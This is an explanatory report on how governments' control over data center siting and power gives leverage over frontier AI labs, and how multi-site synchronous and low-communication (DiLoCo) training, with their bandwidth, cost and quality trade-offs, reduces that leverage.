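# Multi-site AI training and the leverage governments get from electricity and siting

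## What siting control is and why large sites give a government leverage

Siting control is a government's power to grant, delay or refuse the land, permits and grid connection that a data center needs. "Government" here means any authority with such powers, from a county board to a national ministry. Companies that develop advanced AI train their models in data centers, the largest of which use as much electricity as a city. A government that decides where these data centers can be built and how much electricity they can draw therefore has some influence, called energy leverage, over the companies. It could use this leverage to slow private AI labs down or to favor a joint project, meaning a publicly run frontier AI project that several governments share.

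How much the leverage is worth depends on an engineering question. A lab that can train its model only at one enormous site has to find a government willing to host that site. Multi-site training, in which chips at two or more sites linked by a network train a single model, gives the lab another option: it can ask for several modest power connections in different places, and build elsewhere if one host refuses. (A site is one data center campus with its own power connection. A power connection is the physical link, and the contractual right, to draw a stated number of megawatts from the grid at one place.)

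### What a training run does with electricity

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, its parameters, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Training is the search for good values for these parameters. The chips take a batch of data, such as a large collection of text passages, and compute the gradient, a list of small changes to the parameters that would improve the model's results on that batch. They apply the changes and move on to the next batch. Each such round is one step. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes a hypothetical run of about 1.8 million steps, each lasting roughly five seconds.

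Researchers measure the work in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. The total for a run, C, is a product of four quantities:

C = N × s × u × T

N is the number of chips, s the top speed of one chip in FLOP per second, u the share of that speed the chips reach in practice, and T the length of the run in seconds. If each chip, together with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws w watts, then the run needs a power supply of

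P = N × w = C × w / (s × u × T)

Epoch AI's hypothetical training run has a 10-gigawatt power supply and 3.7 million chips with a combined top speed of 2 × 10²² FLOP per second. Running at 30 percent of that speed for 100 days, the chips perform about 5 × 10²⁸ operations. That is a hundred times the total for Grok 4, the largest run when the analysis came out.

The formula for P also implies that a lab with half the power can still complete the same run on the same chips, but in 200 days instead of 100. The lab cannot extend the run indefinitely. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a study that the electricity industry's research institute wrote with Epoch AI, cites a finding that a run longer than 14 or 15 months would be outperformed by one that started later with better chips and algorithms. Better algorithms also reduce the C needed for a given level of ability, and siting authorities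 don't control algorithms.

A training run draws power almost constantly for weeks or months. The chips have to combine their gradients before they can continue, so the whole cluster runs together day and night. Owners also want to keep the chips busy because they are expensive. The Memphis cluster on which the developer xAI trained Grok 3 cost an estimated $7 billion. EPRI expects owners to move a cluster to other work when a run ends, so the site would keep drawing power more or less continuously.

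A megawatt is a million watts and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024, is rated at 700 watts. The rest of the server roughly doubles that, and cooling and other losses bring the total to about 1.5 kilowatts per chip. One megawatt can run about 670 H100s, and one gigawatt about 670,000. Newer chips draw more power and compute much more; in Epoch AI's scenario, a megawatt runs about 370 of them. The American Planning Association (2025) calculated that a 300-megawatt facility running around the clock uses as much electricity as 250,000 US households. At that rate, a gigawatt matches the use of more than 800,000 households.

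### The permissions a site needs

In the United States many different bodies hold a piece of siting control. According to Ungovr's *United States*, a legal reference page reviewed in July 2026, there is no federal permit for a data center as such, and the siting decision falls under state and local law. The main instruments are these:

- Land use and building permits: a city or county decides whether its zoning allows a data center on the plot, and whether construction may start.
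- Environmental permits: state or local agencies, often applying federal clean air and clean water law, license the backup generators, any power plant on the site and the discharge of water.
- Grid connection: the local utility or the regional grid operator studies whether the network can carry the new load, and what has to be built first.
- Transmission approval: an authority of the US state, in most cases, decides whether anyone may build the new high-voltage line that a very large site can require.

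The national government has limited power over siting. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the interstate grid, can approve certain transmission lines over a US state's objection, but only in areas that the Department of Energy has designated. The department had finalized no such areas as of December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025). The main exception is federal land. In a 2025 policy paper, Anthropic, a leading AI lab, complained of "yearslong delays" from overlapping permits, transmission line approvals and grid connections. It asked the government to lease out military and Energy Department land, where state and local zoning would not apply.

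An authority can stop a project without refusing it. *Data Centers and the Limits of Federal Infrastructure Ambition*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, notes that grid operators do not formally approve or deny a data center, but if the upgrades it needs come years late, the developer is no better off than if someone had denied the permit. Local opposition can have a similar effect. Another law firm, Nixon Peabody (2026), counted more than 300 data center bills in over 30 US states by May 2026, and more than 140 local groups blocking or delaying some $60 billion of investment.

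### The argument for energy leverage

The case for thinking that siting control gives a government a hold over AI labs is a chain of four claims.

1. A frontier training run needs a very large supply of power.
2. Few places can deliver it.
3. Governments decide who gets those places.
4. So a government can slow private labs, or put a joint project first.

EPRI estimated that the largest training runs of 2025 used 100 to 150 megawatts and forecast that the largest would use 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030, so the largest runs either already need large amounts of power or soon will.

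There is also fairly good evidence that suitable places are scarce, at least for sites at the top of that range. John Ketchum, head of the large US utility NextEra, said in 2024 that some sites could readily take one gigawatt but that it would "take some work" to accommodate five. When Epoch AI searched US gas power plants for unused capacity, the best single location, Rock Springs in Maryland, had about 800 megawatts. Even the largest US transmission corridors carry only 6 or 7 gigawatts over long distances. However, the developer Crusoe says its Wyoming campus could grow to 10 gigawatts, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* projects that OpenAI's Stargate program will pass 9 gigawatts by 2029 across seven US sites.

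A developer can try to avoid a government's control over siting in two ways. First, it can generate its own electricity on the site and depend less on the grid. But it then needs an air permit for the turbines and usually a gas pipeline, and both require approval, so the developer has replaced one form of siting control with another. Second, it can build abroad. The Congressional Research Service notes that developers who cannot find enough electricity in the United States might build in other countries, where a US authority has no say over the site.

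Multi-site training weakens the claim that few places are suitable, because that claim assumes one site must host the whole run. If a lab can divide the run, it can use sites able to host only part of it, and there are many more of those. Epoch AI's scenario spreads a 10-gigawatt run over 23 existing gas plants between Illinois, Philadelphia and Georgia, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and connects them with 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber. Epoch AI estimates that the run would take at most 5 percent longer than at a single site, and that the network would add less than 1 percent to the cost of construction. It concluded that utilities "unable or unwilling to offer multi-gigawatt sites" would probably not hold back the growth of AI training.

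That conclusion assumes that the lab can get the smaller sites. Epoch AI itself doubts that those 23 plants could spare that much capacity in practice, and uses them as an indication of what might be available nearby. Each replacement site also needs its own zoning decision, environmental permits and grid connection, and the fiber between sites crosses state lines and needs permits too. A lab that spreads out therefore replaces one hard negotiation with about two dozen easier ones. It can go around any authority that refuses if the authorities act separately, but it gains much less if they act together or all answer to the same national government. The argument for energy leverage fails only if the particular lab can get replacement sites soon enough to matter.

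### Denying sites and giving priority

A government can use its control over siting to deny sites to private labs or to give priority to a joint project. Multi-site training does not affect these two uses equally.

New York offers the closest real case of denial. In July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an order that halts the building of large data centers in the state for up to a year, according to ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) explains that the state's environmental department must set aside permit applications for data centers of 50 megawatts or more until another agency completes a statewide environmental review. Applications that were already complete go ahead, and local permits are unaffected. Research facilities and Empire AI, the state's own AI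 consortium, are exempt. The order's stated purpose is to protect the environment and the grid, not to slow AI labs. But a government seeking leverage through energy would want an order of the same form, because private developers wait while a public AI project continues. A stricter bill, with thresholds as low as 1 megawatt, was on its way to the governor's desk in early December, according to Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*.

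The only example so far of a government giving an AI project priority is a thought experiment. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that if the US government pooled the country's AI chips in one national project, it could assemble the equivalent of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027. These would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average of 5.7. The government would get the power by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets it have its own equipment orders filled first and, on Berg and Ho's reading, requisition electricity from nearby plants. The original Manhattan Project had a similar priority rating for its supplies. The paper's power figure looks low because it appears to assume that chips working at 40 percent of their top speed draw 40 percent of their full power. Without that discount, the project would need about 18 gigawatts,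 which would be a good deal harder to bring to one place, even with emergency powers.

To deny a lab the power it needs, a government has to block every site the lab might use, and multi-site training gives the lab many more options. Giving priority to a willing joint project requires approving only one site, and private labs can't prevent that by building elsewhere. Multi-site training does make priority less valuable, however. A joint project with the only 5-gigawatt site in the region has a large advantage over labs that cannot train without such a site, but a much smaller one over labs that can get the same power from ten ordinary connections. When power or equipment is short, giving the joint project priority also partly denies private labs, because they have to wait longer for supplies such as transformers.

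### The facts that decide the question

One is the cost of spreading a training run across sites. Epoch AI estimates that this cost is close to trivial, yet developers still plan giant campuses. *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, takes this as a sign that labs lose a substantial amount of efficiency when they divide a run. EPRI suggests that developers may still have good large sites available. Epoch AI thinks they prefer one campus because it is simpler to run and will suit whatever training methods come next. If Transformer is right, refusing a lab its large site does real harm to the lab. If either of the other explanations is right, the lab would be inconvenienced but could divide the run among several sites.

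Another is how easily a lab can get small connections, which depends largely on what counts as small. New York's 50-megawatt threshold applies to facilities on the same or adjoining land, according to the law firm Davis Polk, so two distant sites of 40 megawatts each would be exempt from the pause. But a 10-gigawatt run would need 250 sites of that size. The sites in Epoch AI's scenario, at 300 to 800 megawatts each, are small compared with a 10-gigawatt campus, but New York's order would cover all of them.

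The last is who regulates the connections, which US authorities are still arguing about. Smaller data centers usually connect to a local utility's distribution network, which US states regulate, while those of several hundred megawatts usually connect to the transmission grid, where FERC has a role. PJM, the grid operator for a region that includes Virginia, wanted to be able to cut off large users that bring no new generation. FERC rejected most of that plan in October 2026, partly because it intruded on the states' jurisdiction (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). A month later, PJM and other grid operators filed new proposals (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). If each state keeps its own rules, a lab can build in the most welcoming one, but it gains little by spreading its sites across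 US states if a single federal rule covers every large connection.

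## Sharing every training step between distant data centers

How much a lab loses by dividing a training run between sites depends largely on how often the sites have to exchange results. In synchronous training, they do this at every step, and no site starts the next step until all of them have finished. This puts a heavy load on the network, but it has long been the normal way to train leading models. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, reported that GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Grok were all trained this way. Synchronous training across several sites uses the same arithmetic as training at one site, so the quality of the model does not suffer. The lab only needs more time and network equipment, and it can estimate both.

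### One step across several sites

Sites normally share a step through data parallelism, which means that every site holds a full copy of the model and works on its own part of the batch. A step then goes like this:

1. The lab splits the batch. Training text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each site gets a number of tokens in proportion to its computing power.
2. Each site computes a gradient from its own tokens.
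3. The sites carry out an all-reduce, an exchange that leaves every site with the average of all the gradients.
4. Each site applies this average to its copy of the model. All copies change in the same way, so they are still identical when the next step begins.

The sites can differ in size. In an example from Patel and colleagues, one campus has 100,000 chips and another has 75,000. The second processes about three quarters as much data, and its gradient gets correspondingly less weight in the average. Epoch AI notes that a lab can change these shares from step to step, so it could also give less work to a site that is short of power for a few hours.

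The simplest all-reduce would send every gradient to one central site, overloading that site's connections. A ring all-reduce avoids this. Suppose sites A, B and C form a ring, and their gradients have only three numbers each: (1, 4, 2) at A, (3, 0, 5) at B and (2, 2, 2) at C. At the same time, A sends its first number to B, B sends its second to C, and C sends its third to A. Each site adds the number it receives to its own and sends the sum to the next site, which adds its own number. C now has the total for the first number (6), A for the second (6) and B for the third (9). In two more rounds, the sites pass these totals around the ring until every site has (6, 6, 9), and dividing by three gives the average.

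Real gradients have trillions of numbers, so each site cuts its gradient into as many pieces as there are sites and treats each piece like one of the numbers above. Epoch AI's version uses both directions of the ring at once. With M sites, each link carries (M − 1)/M of a full gradient in each direction, or 96 percent for a ring of 23. Adding another site hardly changes that load, but even a small new site needs connections with enough bandwidth to carry almost a full gradient.

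### What can cross long distances

Large training runs combine data parallelism with other ways of dividing the work among chips. In tensor parallelism, several chips share each large multiplication inside the model. The model processes its input in a series of stages called layers, and the chips must combine their partial results several times in every layer.

Suppose a model has 100 layers and each layer needs four such exchanges per batch. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel one way between sites 1,000 kilometers apart, including equipment delays, so the 400 exchanges would add four seconds to every batch. The same exchanges are quick inside a data center. The chips that trained Meta's Llama 3 each had a 400-gigabit-per-second connection with delays of tens of microseconds, according to *HALoS* (2025), a paper on training over slow networks.

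Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different groups of chips. The first group passes its intermediate results to the second and later gets gradients back. The groups exchange less data than in tensor parallelism, but they have to wait for one another, and distance makes the waits longer. If each site held only some of the layers, a power loss at one site would stop the whole run.

Epoch AI's design therefore keeps both methods inside each site and uses only data parallelism between sites. The sites exchange data once per step, after several seconds of computing, so a delay of tens of milliseconds matters little.

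Developers can choose whether to split a pipeline between data centers. The chip maker NVIDIA advises against using tensor parallelism between data centers but considers pipeline and data parallelism suitable. *CrossPipe* (2025) offers a method for scheduling pipelines so that chips spend less time waiting for distant sites. *GeoPipe* (2025) describes a working pipeline on 64 Huawei chips in three data centers, connected by an optical network designed to lose no data. That system is very small, and there is better evidence that data parallelism works at scale.

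### Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design

Epoch AI's scenario from October 2025, with its 23 sites on a 4,800-kilometer ring, is the most detailed public calculation of the network that synchronous training needs. Its model is a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters. A router sends each token to a few specialized parts of the model, called experts, so only 4 trillion parameters are used for any one token. The model trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. By comparison, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model with published training details at the time, had 2 trillion parameters and trained on more than 30 trillion tokens.

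The size of the batch decides how often the sites have to exchange gradients. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, so the model needs fewer steps, but the benefit fades. Beyond a certain point, the critical batch size, adding more data to a step speeds up training very little. Epoch AI took its estimate from Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, who found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training data. For 2,000 trillion tokens that gives 1.1 billion tokens per batch. The length of a step follows:

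2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion tokens per step ≈ 1.8 million steps

100 days ÷ 1.8 million steps ≈ 4.8 seconds per step

This is close to current practice. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that Meta's chips combined their gradients every 6.2 seconds while training a Llama model of about 400 billion parameters.

To keep the slowdown within 5 percent, Epoch AI allows each exchange 250 milliseconds of a five-second step, and assumes that the chips do nothing else in the meantime. The gradient has one number for each of the 72 trillion parameters, including those that a particular token does not use, and each number takes up 16 bits. The links between neighboring sites carry 6 petabits per second (Pbps) in each direction, a petabit being a million billion bits. The exchange time has two parts:

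Sending the data: 72 trillion × 16 bits = 1.15 petabits, and 1.15 petabits ÷ 6 Pbps ≈ 190 milliseconds

Travel through the fiber: 4,800 km × 5 microseconds per km = 24 milliseconds

The total is about 216 milliseconds, or 4.5 percent of a 4.8-second step. Switches at the 23 sites add less than a millisecond.

Patel and colleagues were more pessimistic about distance. They calculated that a signal needs 43 milliseconds to cross the United States and return, a delay they thought standard synchronous training would struggle to overcome. In the long run, they expected this delay to limit training more than bandwidth, because a company digging a trench can lay many more fibers in it at little extra cost. Epoch AI's numbers suggest the delay matters less. If the sites exchange data once per step and a step takes almost five seconds, 43 milliseconds is less than 1 percent of the step. Epoch AI's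 ring could be nearly twice as long, about 9,000 kilometers, before the exchange took up more than 5 percent of the step, so a lab can look for sites across most of a continent.

The bandwidth is harder to provide. Epoch AI's design needs six petabits per second (Pbps) on every link, which is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable. In a 2025 statement quoted in Lockwood's notes on training across clusters, Microsoft said its network for AI data centers supported up to 400 terabits per second. Each link in Epoch AI's design needs 15 times as much. Patel and colleagues thought that about 5 Pbps was feasible between campuses in one region, but only 1 Pbps between regions.

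### How close the design is to its limit

Each row of the table below changes one thing in Epoch AI's design and keeps the rest the same, including the 10 gigawatts of chips. All rows assume that the chips are idle during the exchange.

| Case | Step (seconds) | Exchange (seconds) | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's design | 4.8 | 0.22 | 4.5% |
| Batch of 550 million tokens | 2.4 | 0.22 | 9% |
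| Batch of 63 million tokens | 0.27 | 0.22 | 79% |
| 144 trillion parameters, 4 trillion active | 4.8 | 0.41 | 9% |
| 4 trillion parameters, all active | 4.8 | 0.03 | 0.7% |
| Links of 1 Pbps | 4.8 | 1.18 | 25% |
| Links of 400 terabits per second | 4.8 | 2.90 | 61% |

The design has little margin. The added time exceeds 5 percent if the batch falls below about 1 billion tokens, or if the model grows beyond about 80 trillion parameters while the number of active parameters stays the same. Mixture-of-experts models make the exchange harder because the sites have to send gradients for all the parameters, while the chips spend computing time only on the active ones.

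The batch size is the least certain number. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, used batches of up to 63 million tokens, about a seventeenth of what Epoch AI assumes. Bergsma and colleagues tested models of up to about 3 billion parameters, using thousands of times less data than Epoch AI's run would. The exponents they report for the growth of the critical batch size range from about 0.46 to 0.53. When the amount of data grows ten-thousandfold, that difference changes the projected critical batch size by a factor of 1.8.

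There are also reasons to doubt the theory behind the extrapolation. In *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the original account of critical batch size does not fit runs with a now common training schedule that keeps the size of the updates constant for most of the run. Bergsma and colleagues used a schedule in which the updates shrink steadily. But mixture-of-experts models may tolerate larger batches. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) points out that if a model has 256 experts and sends each token to eight of them, each expert receives only about 3 percent of the batch. Most of the parameters belong to experts, so even a huge batch is fairly small for most of the model.

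Large batches have a cost that Epoch AI's 5 percent leaves out. Bergsma and colleagues use this formula for the number of tokens D that a model needs to reach a given quality:

D = D_min × (1 + B / B_crit)

D_min is the number of tokens the run would need with very small batches, B is the batch size and B_crit is the critical batch size. When B equals B_crit, the run needs twice the minimum number of tokens, so half the computing in Epoch AI's run serves only to finish it sooner. The formula for the critical batch size also takes D_min as its input, but Epoch AI used all 2,000 trillion tokens. If the run uses twice the minimum, D_min is 1,000 trillion and the critical batch size is around 800 million tokens. A step then lasts about 3.5 seconds, and the exchange adds 6 percent to that time. Links of 8 Pbps would bring the increase back below 5 percent.

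This extra computing comes mainly from the number of chips, not the distance between sites. A single campus with 3.7 million chips would also need large batches, since a batch of 1.1 billion tokens is only about 300 tokens per chip. But a single campus can reduce its batch size with less added waiting. At half the critical size, the formula gives 1.5 times the minimum number of tokens instead of twice, a saving of 25 percent. A multi-site run would lose part of that saving because it would exchange gradients twice as often, raising the waiting to 9 percent. It would still finish about 22 percent sooner than Epoch AI's version, provided that the chips stay equally busy. Epoch AI chose the 5 percent target for waiting, and a lab might do better to exceed it.

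Labs can also avoid some of the waiting. The chips compute the gradients for the model's last layers first, so the sites can start exchanging those while the chips work on the earlier layers. Epoch AI left this overlap out to keep its estimate conservative. If a lab could overlap most of the exchange with computing, even links of 1 Pbps might be enough, since at that speed the exchange would take 1.2 seconds of a 4.8-second step.

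### NVIDIA's test over 1,000 kilometers

In 2025 NVIDIA measured how much speed a real system loses when training is split between distant data centers. It first ran training for Nemotron-4 340B, a language model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 chips in one data center in Chicago. It then used the same number of chips, split equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers away. A signal took 21 milliseconds to go there and back.

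NVIDIA used a hierarchical all-reduce, which sends as little as possible over the long link. First, the chips in each data center add up their gradients, leaving each chip with the local total for one slice of the model. Then the two data centers exchange these totals slice by slice, and the chips within each data center share the finished slices. The software also split the long-distance traffic into chunks and sent them while the chips were computing.

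The chips reached 51 percent of their top speed at one site and 49 percent when split between two sites, a loss of just under 4 percent of throughput. This is close to Epoch AI's estimate, and it comes from a measurement on thousands of chips over a real long-distance connection. It is good evidence that a distance of 1,000 kilometers is not an obstacle in itself.

NVIDIA's two-site Nemotron run is weaker evidence for a 10-gigawatt run. Epoch AI's cluster has 1,200 times as many chips, spread over 23 sites. Nemotron also uses all its parameters for every token, so its chips do about 18 times as much computing per parameter exchanged as they would in Epoch AI's model. NVIDIA reports the link's delay but not its bandwidth or the batch size, the two numbers Epoch AI's result mainly depends on. NVIDIA also sells the chips and network equipment such a system needs.

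A throughput test is little guide to reliability over a run of several months. In synchronous training every chip waits for the slowest one, and Patel and colleagues note that a single chip running 10 percent slow delays the whole run by 10 percent. They describe a run at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in which a growing number of slow chips brought the cluster down from 40 to 30 percent of its top speed before engineers removed them. Slow chips can delay a run at a single site too, but long links add more places where something can fail, which Epoch AI lists among the disadvantages of its own design.

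*Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) calls synchronous training infeasible over a wide-area network because the links are long, have low capacity and are often faster in one direction than the other. It proposes adding special chips to the network that copy and sum the updates in transit. It disagrees with Epoch AI mostly about what network the lab has. Epoch AI's result holds for a lab that owns fiber reserved for training. Epoch AI agrees that ordinary connections are too slow, because an internet link of 10 gigabits per second with a delay of 100 milliseconds could handle a model of only 560 million parameters if each exchange has to take less than a second.

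### What the network costs

Epoch AI puts the price of that fiber network at $410 million. About $290 million of that is for buying and burying the fiber. Burial costs some $53,000 per kilometer, and the material for 120 pairs of fibers adds $6,700 per kilometer. Each pair carries 64 channels, which are beams of slightly different colors, and each channel carries 800 gigabits per second. The other $120 million buys switches, about 240 for each site. Epoch AI estimates that the data centers cost $90 billion to build, so the network adds less than half a percent to that. The servers cost another $150 billion.

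This leaves out an expensive component. Each channel needs a transceiver at both ends, a module that turns electrical signals into light and back. With 120 pairs of 64 channels, a link has 7,680 channels, and the ring has 23 links:

7,680 × 23 × 2 ≈ 353,000 transceivers

Epoch AI's cost table has no entry for them. The links average about 210 kilometers, which is too long for the simpler type of 800-gigabit module, 800ZR, whose range is 120 kilometers according to a Cisco data sheet. The more powerful 800ZR+ can cover over 1,000 kilometers on lines with amplifiers.

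In *800G Coherent Pluggable Shipments to Exceed $1B Revenue in 2026* (2025), the market research firm Cignal AI forecast that manufacturers would ship over 200,000 modules of the two types in 2026 for just over $1 billion, or roughly $5,000 each. At this price, the transceivers for the ring would cost about $1.8 billion, more than four times Epoch AI's figure for the entire network. The network's total cost would rise to $2.2 billion, or 2.4 percent of the cost of construction.

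Epoch AI's allowance for amplifiers also looks too low. Light fades as it travels, so a long route needs amplifiers every 60 to 100 kilometers, according to Patel and colleagues. The ring would have 48 to 80 amplifier stations, each serving 120 pairs of fibers. Epoch AI estimates that amplifiers cost $500 to $1,000 per kilometer, or at most $4.8 million for the ring. That is only a few hundred dollars per pair at each station. If the estimate is actually for a single pair, the amplifiers would cost $290 million to $580 million, and the whole network would come to about 3 percent of construction costs.

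Prices have also risen since then. EconoTimes' *RETN Says AI Demand Pushed Optical Networking Prices Up About 50%* (2026) reports that the network operator RETN saw prices rise by that much between the start of the year and November. If all the optical equipment costs 50 percent more, the network would cost about $4 billion, or 4.4 percent of construction costs, which is roughly ten times Epoch AI's estimate. The "under 1 percent" figure holds only if the comparison includes the servers and prices stay at the earlier level. But a lab that has $240 billion for data centers and servers can afford $4 billion to connect them, so the corrected price doesn't give a government much more leverage than the original one.

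Getting the equipment in time may be harder. The ring needs more long-distance transceivers than Cignal AI expected the whole industry to ship in 2026. RETN said that typical delivery times for optical equipment had grown from about three months to 12 to 15 months, and that fiber could remain scarce until at least 2028. But supply is growing quickly. Meta began the first large deployments of 800ZR+ modules between AI sites in early 2026, according to Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Doubles to $7.7 Billion in 1Q26* (2026). The firm now expects sales of optical equipment for multi-site training to reach $9.1 billion in 2030, according to a summary in its *3Q26 Vendor Reports and Key Takeaways*. A lab can order the equipment while it builds the data centers, so the delay matters most to a lab that decides to spread out only after an authority has refused it a large site.

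The lab may not have to dig all 4,800 kilometers of trench either. Patel and colleagues write that most US metropolitan areas have plenty of unused fiber, and that cables already run along most major roads, railways and power lines. Where the lab can lease or buy enough existing fiber, it doesn't need to dig or get permits to dig.

The network limits how small a site can be. Every site has to receive and pass on almost the whole gradient, so it needs two 6 Pbps links however much power it draws. Epoch AI's smallest site, at about 300 megawatts, has about 1,530 server racks with network ports for 44 Pbps in total, which is more than enough. A 40-megawatt site, small enough to escape New York's pause on permits, would have about 200 racks and ports for 6 Pbps, half of what it needs. A site with these servers would have to draw more than 80 megawatts, even if it used every port for the ring.

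The cost of the links also grows with the number of sites. A 10-gigawatt run spread over 250 sites of 40 megawatts each would need 3.8 million transceivers. At $5,000 each, they would cost $19 billion, about a fifth of the price of the data centers. To do a run this large on such small sites, a lab has to find a way to exchange much less data or exchange it less often.

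## Training that synchronizes rarely, and what it costs in quality

Low-communication training cuts the traffic between sites by letting each site take many training steps alone before they combine their changes. In Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt run, this would reduce the speed each link needs from 6 petabits per second to about 2.4 terabits per second, which a lab could rent. But the sites train slightly different models between exchanges, and the combined model can end up worse than one trained synchronously. This loss of quality is much less certain than the bandwidth saving, because tests so far have used much smaller models.

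### One round of DiLoCo

The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which a Google DeepMind team introduced in 2023. It divides the chips into learners, groups that each train their own copy of the model. In the simplest arrangement, each site is one learner. A round goes like this:

1. All learners start with the same parameters.
2. Each learner takes H steps on its own share of the data, using an ordinary training algorithm (the inner optimizer). It exchanges nothing with the others during this time.
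3. Each learner subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with.
4. The learners average these differences.
5. A second algorithm, the outer optimizer, treats the average as a gradient and uses it to update the starting parameters. Every learner gets the result and begins the next round.

Write θ for the parameters at the start of the round, M for the number of learners, and θ₁ to θ_M for the learners' parameters after their H steps. Then:

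Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)] / M

new θ = OuterOpt(θ, Δ)

If the outer optimizer simply subtracted Δ, the new model would be the average of the learners' models. The DiLoCo team got much better models with a rule called Nesterov momentum, according to a later Google paper by Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. This rule keeps a running total, B, of past changes:

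B = μ × (previous B) + Δ

new θ = θ − η × (Δ + μ × B)

Here μ sets how much of the past changes to keep, and η scales the update. Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 and three learners move it to 0.90, 0.94 and 0.98. The differences are 0.10, 0.06 and 0.02, so their average, Δ, is 0.06, and plain averaging would give 0.94. With μ = 0.9 and η = 0.7, the parameter falls by 0.08 instead, to 0.92. If Δ is 0.06 again in the next round, B grows to 0.114 and the parameter falls by 0.11. The parameter moves faster when successive changes point the same way, while changes that alternate in direction largely cancel out.

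The learners exchange data once per round of H steps instead of once per step, which cuts total traffic by a factor of H. However, the original DiLoCo sends all the parameters at once, so the links are idle for most of the round and the chips are idle during the transfer.

### Sending the model in pieces

Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version from the same team, spreads the traffic out by splitting the parameters into fragments and synchronizing them on different steps. Google's 2026 tests used 24 fragments and synchronized each one every 24 steps, so one fragment crossed the network at every step.

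The learners also keep training while a fragment is being sent, and add the combined version to their models a few steps later. By then it is slightly out of date, but this does little harm if the delay is short. Google used a delay of two steps. Finally, Streaming DiLoCo rounds the numbers it sends to 4 bits each, instead of the usual 16.

With these settings, Epoch AI's model of 72 trillion parameters would need the following link speed:

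72 trillion ÷ 24 fragments = 3 trillion numbers per fragment

3 trillion × 4 bits = 12 terabits

12 terabits ÷ 5 seconds per step = 2.4 terabits per second

Synchronous training needs 2,500 times as much bandwidth as sending one rounded fragment at a time. Sending a fragment instead of the whole model reduces the bandwidth needed by a factor of 24, and rounding reduces it by a factor of 4. The remaining factor of 26 comes from having more time, because a fragment can take up to five seconds to send, while a synchronous exchange has about 0.19 seconds.

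A link of 2.4 terabits per second needs three 800-gigabit channels instead of 7,680. The ring of 23 sites would need 138 long-distance transceivers, for about $700,000, instead of 353,000. One pair of fibers can carry far more than three channels, so the lab could rent part of an existing line and would not need permits to dig. A run spread over 250 sites of 40 megawatts would need only 1,500 transceivers, for about $7.5 million instead of $19 billion.

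Distance hardly matters either. A signal takes a tenth of a second to travel 20,000 kilometers through fiber, halfway around the Earth, and each exchange has ten seconds, the length of two training steps, to finish. The traffic would use about 1 percent of the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA, so the sites could be on different continents.

### Why the model can get worse

Between exchanges, the learners' copies drift apart. For a simplified version of DiLoCo, Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, give an upper limit on the expected squared distance between two copies:

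2 × a² × σ² × H

where a is the learning rate, which sets the size of the learners' steps, and σ² is a limit on the random variation in their gradients. Doubling the number of steps between exchanges doubles the limit.

Averaging also weakens the changes. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that different learners' changes point in almost unrelated directions, so the average of M changes is about 1/√M as long as a single one. With four learners, it is half as long. Google corrects for this by averaging the lengths and directions separately. With 16 learners and a model of 2 billion parameters, this raised the average score on text tests from 52.7 to 54.5, and on vision tests from 28.2 to 33.6.

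*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) measured how quality depends on the number of learners. The learners trained models with 178 million and 512 million parameters and exchanged changes every 30 steps. However many learners there were, they split the same total amount of data and the same total batch. The table compares each model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting unseen text, with the loss of a synchronously trained model. Positive numbers mean the model did worse than the synchronous one. IsoLoCo, a variant that Horoi and colleagues developed, evens out the averaged change so that a few strong directions don't dominate it.

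| Learners | DiLoCo, 178 million | DiLoCo, 512 million | IsoLoCo, 178 million | IsoLoCo, 512 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4% | −0.1% | −1.4% | −1.7% |
| 8 | +2.4% | +1.6% | +0.3% | −0.9% |
| 16 | +4.3% | +2.8% | +1.7% | −0.2% |
| 32 | +6.8% | +5.1% | +3.9% | +1.6% |
| 64 | +10.9% | +8.7% | +6.3% | +3.2% |
| 128 | +16.5% | – | +9.7% | – |

A single learner does slightly better than synchronous training because the outer optimizer helps even when there are no other learners' updates to combine. A lab with one site could also use that optimizer, so the loss in quality from splitting up is the increase from the first row. For IsoLoCo with eight learners and 512 million parameters, that increase is 0.8 percent.

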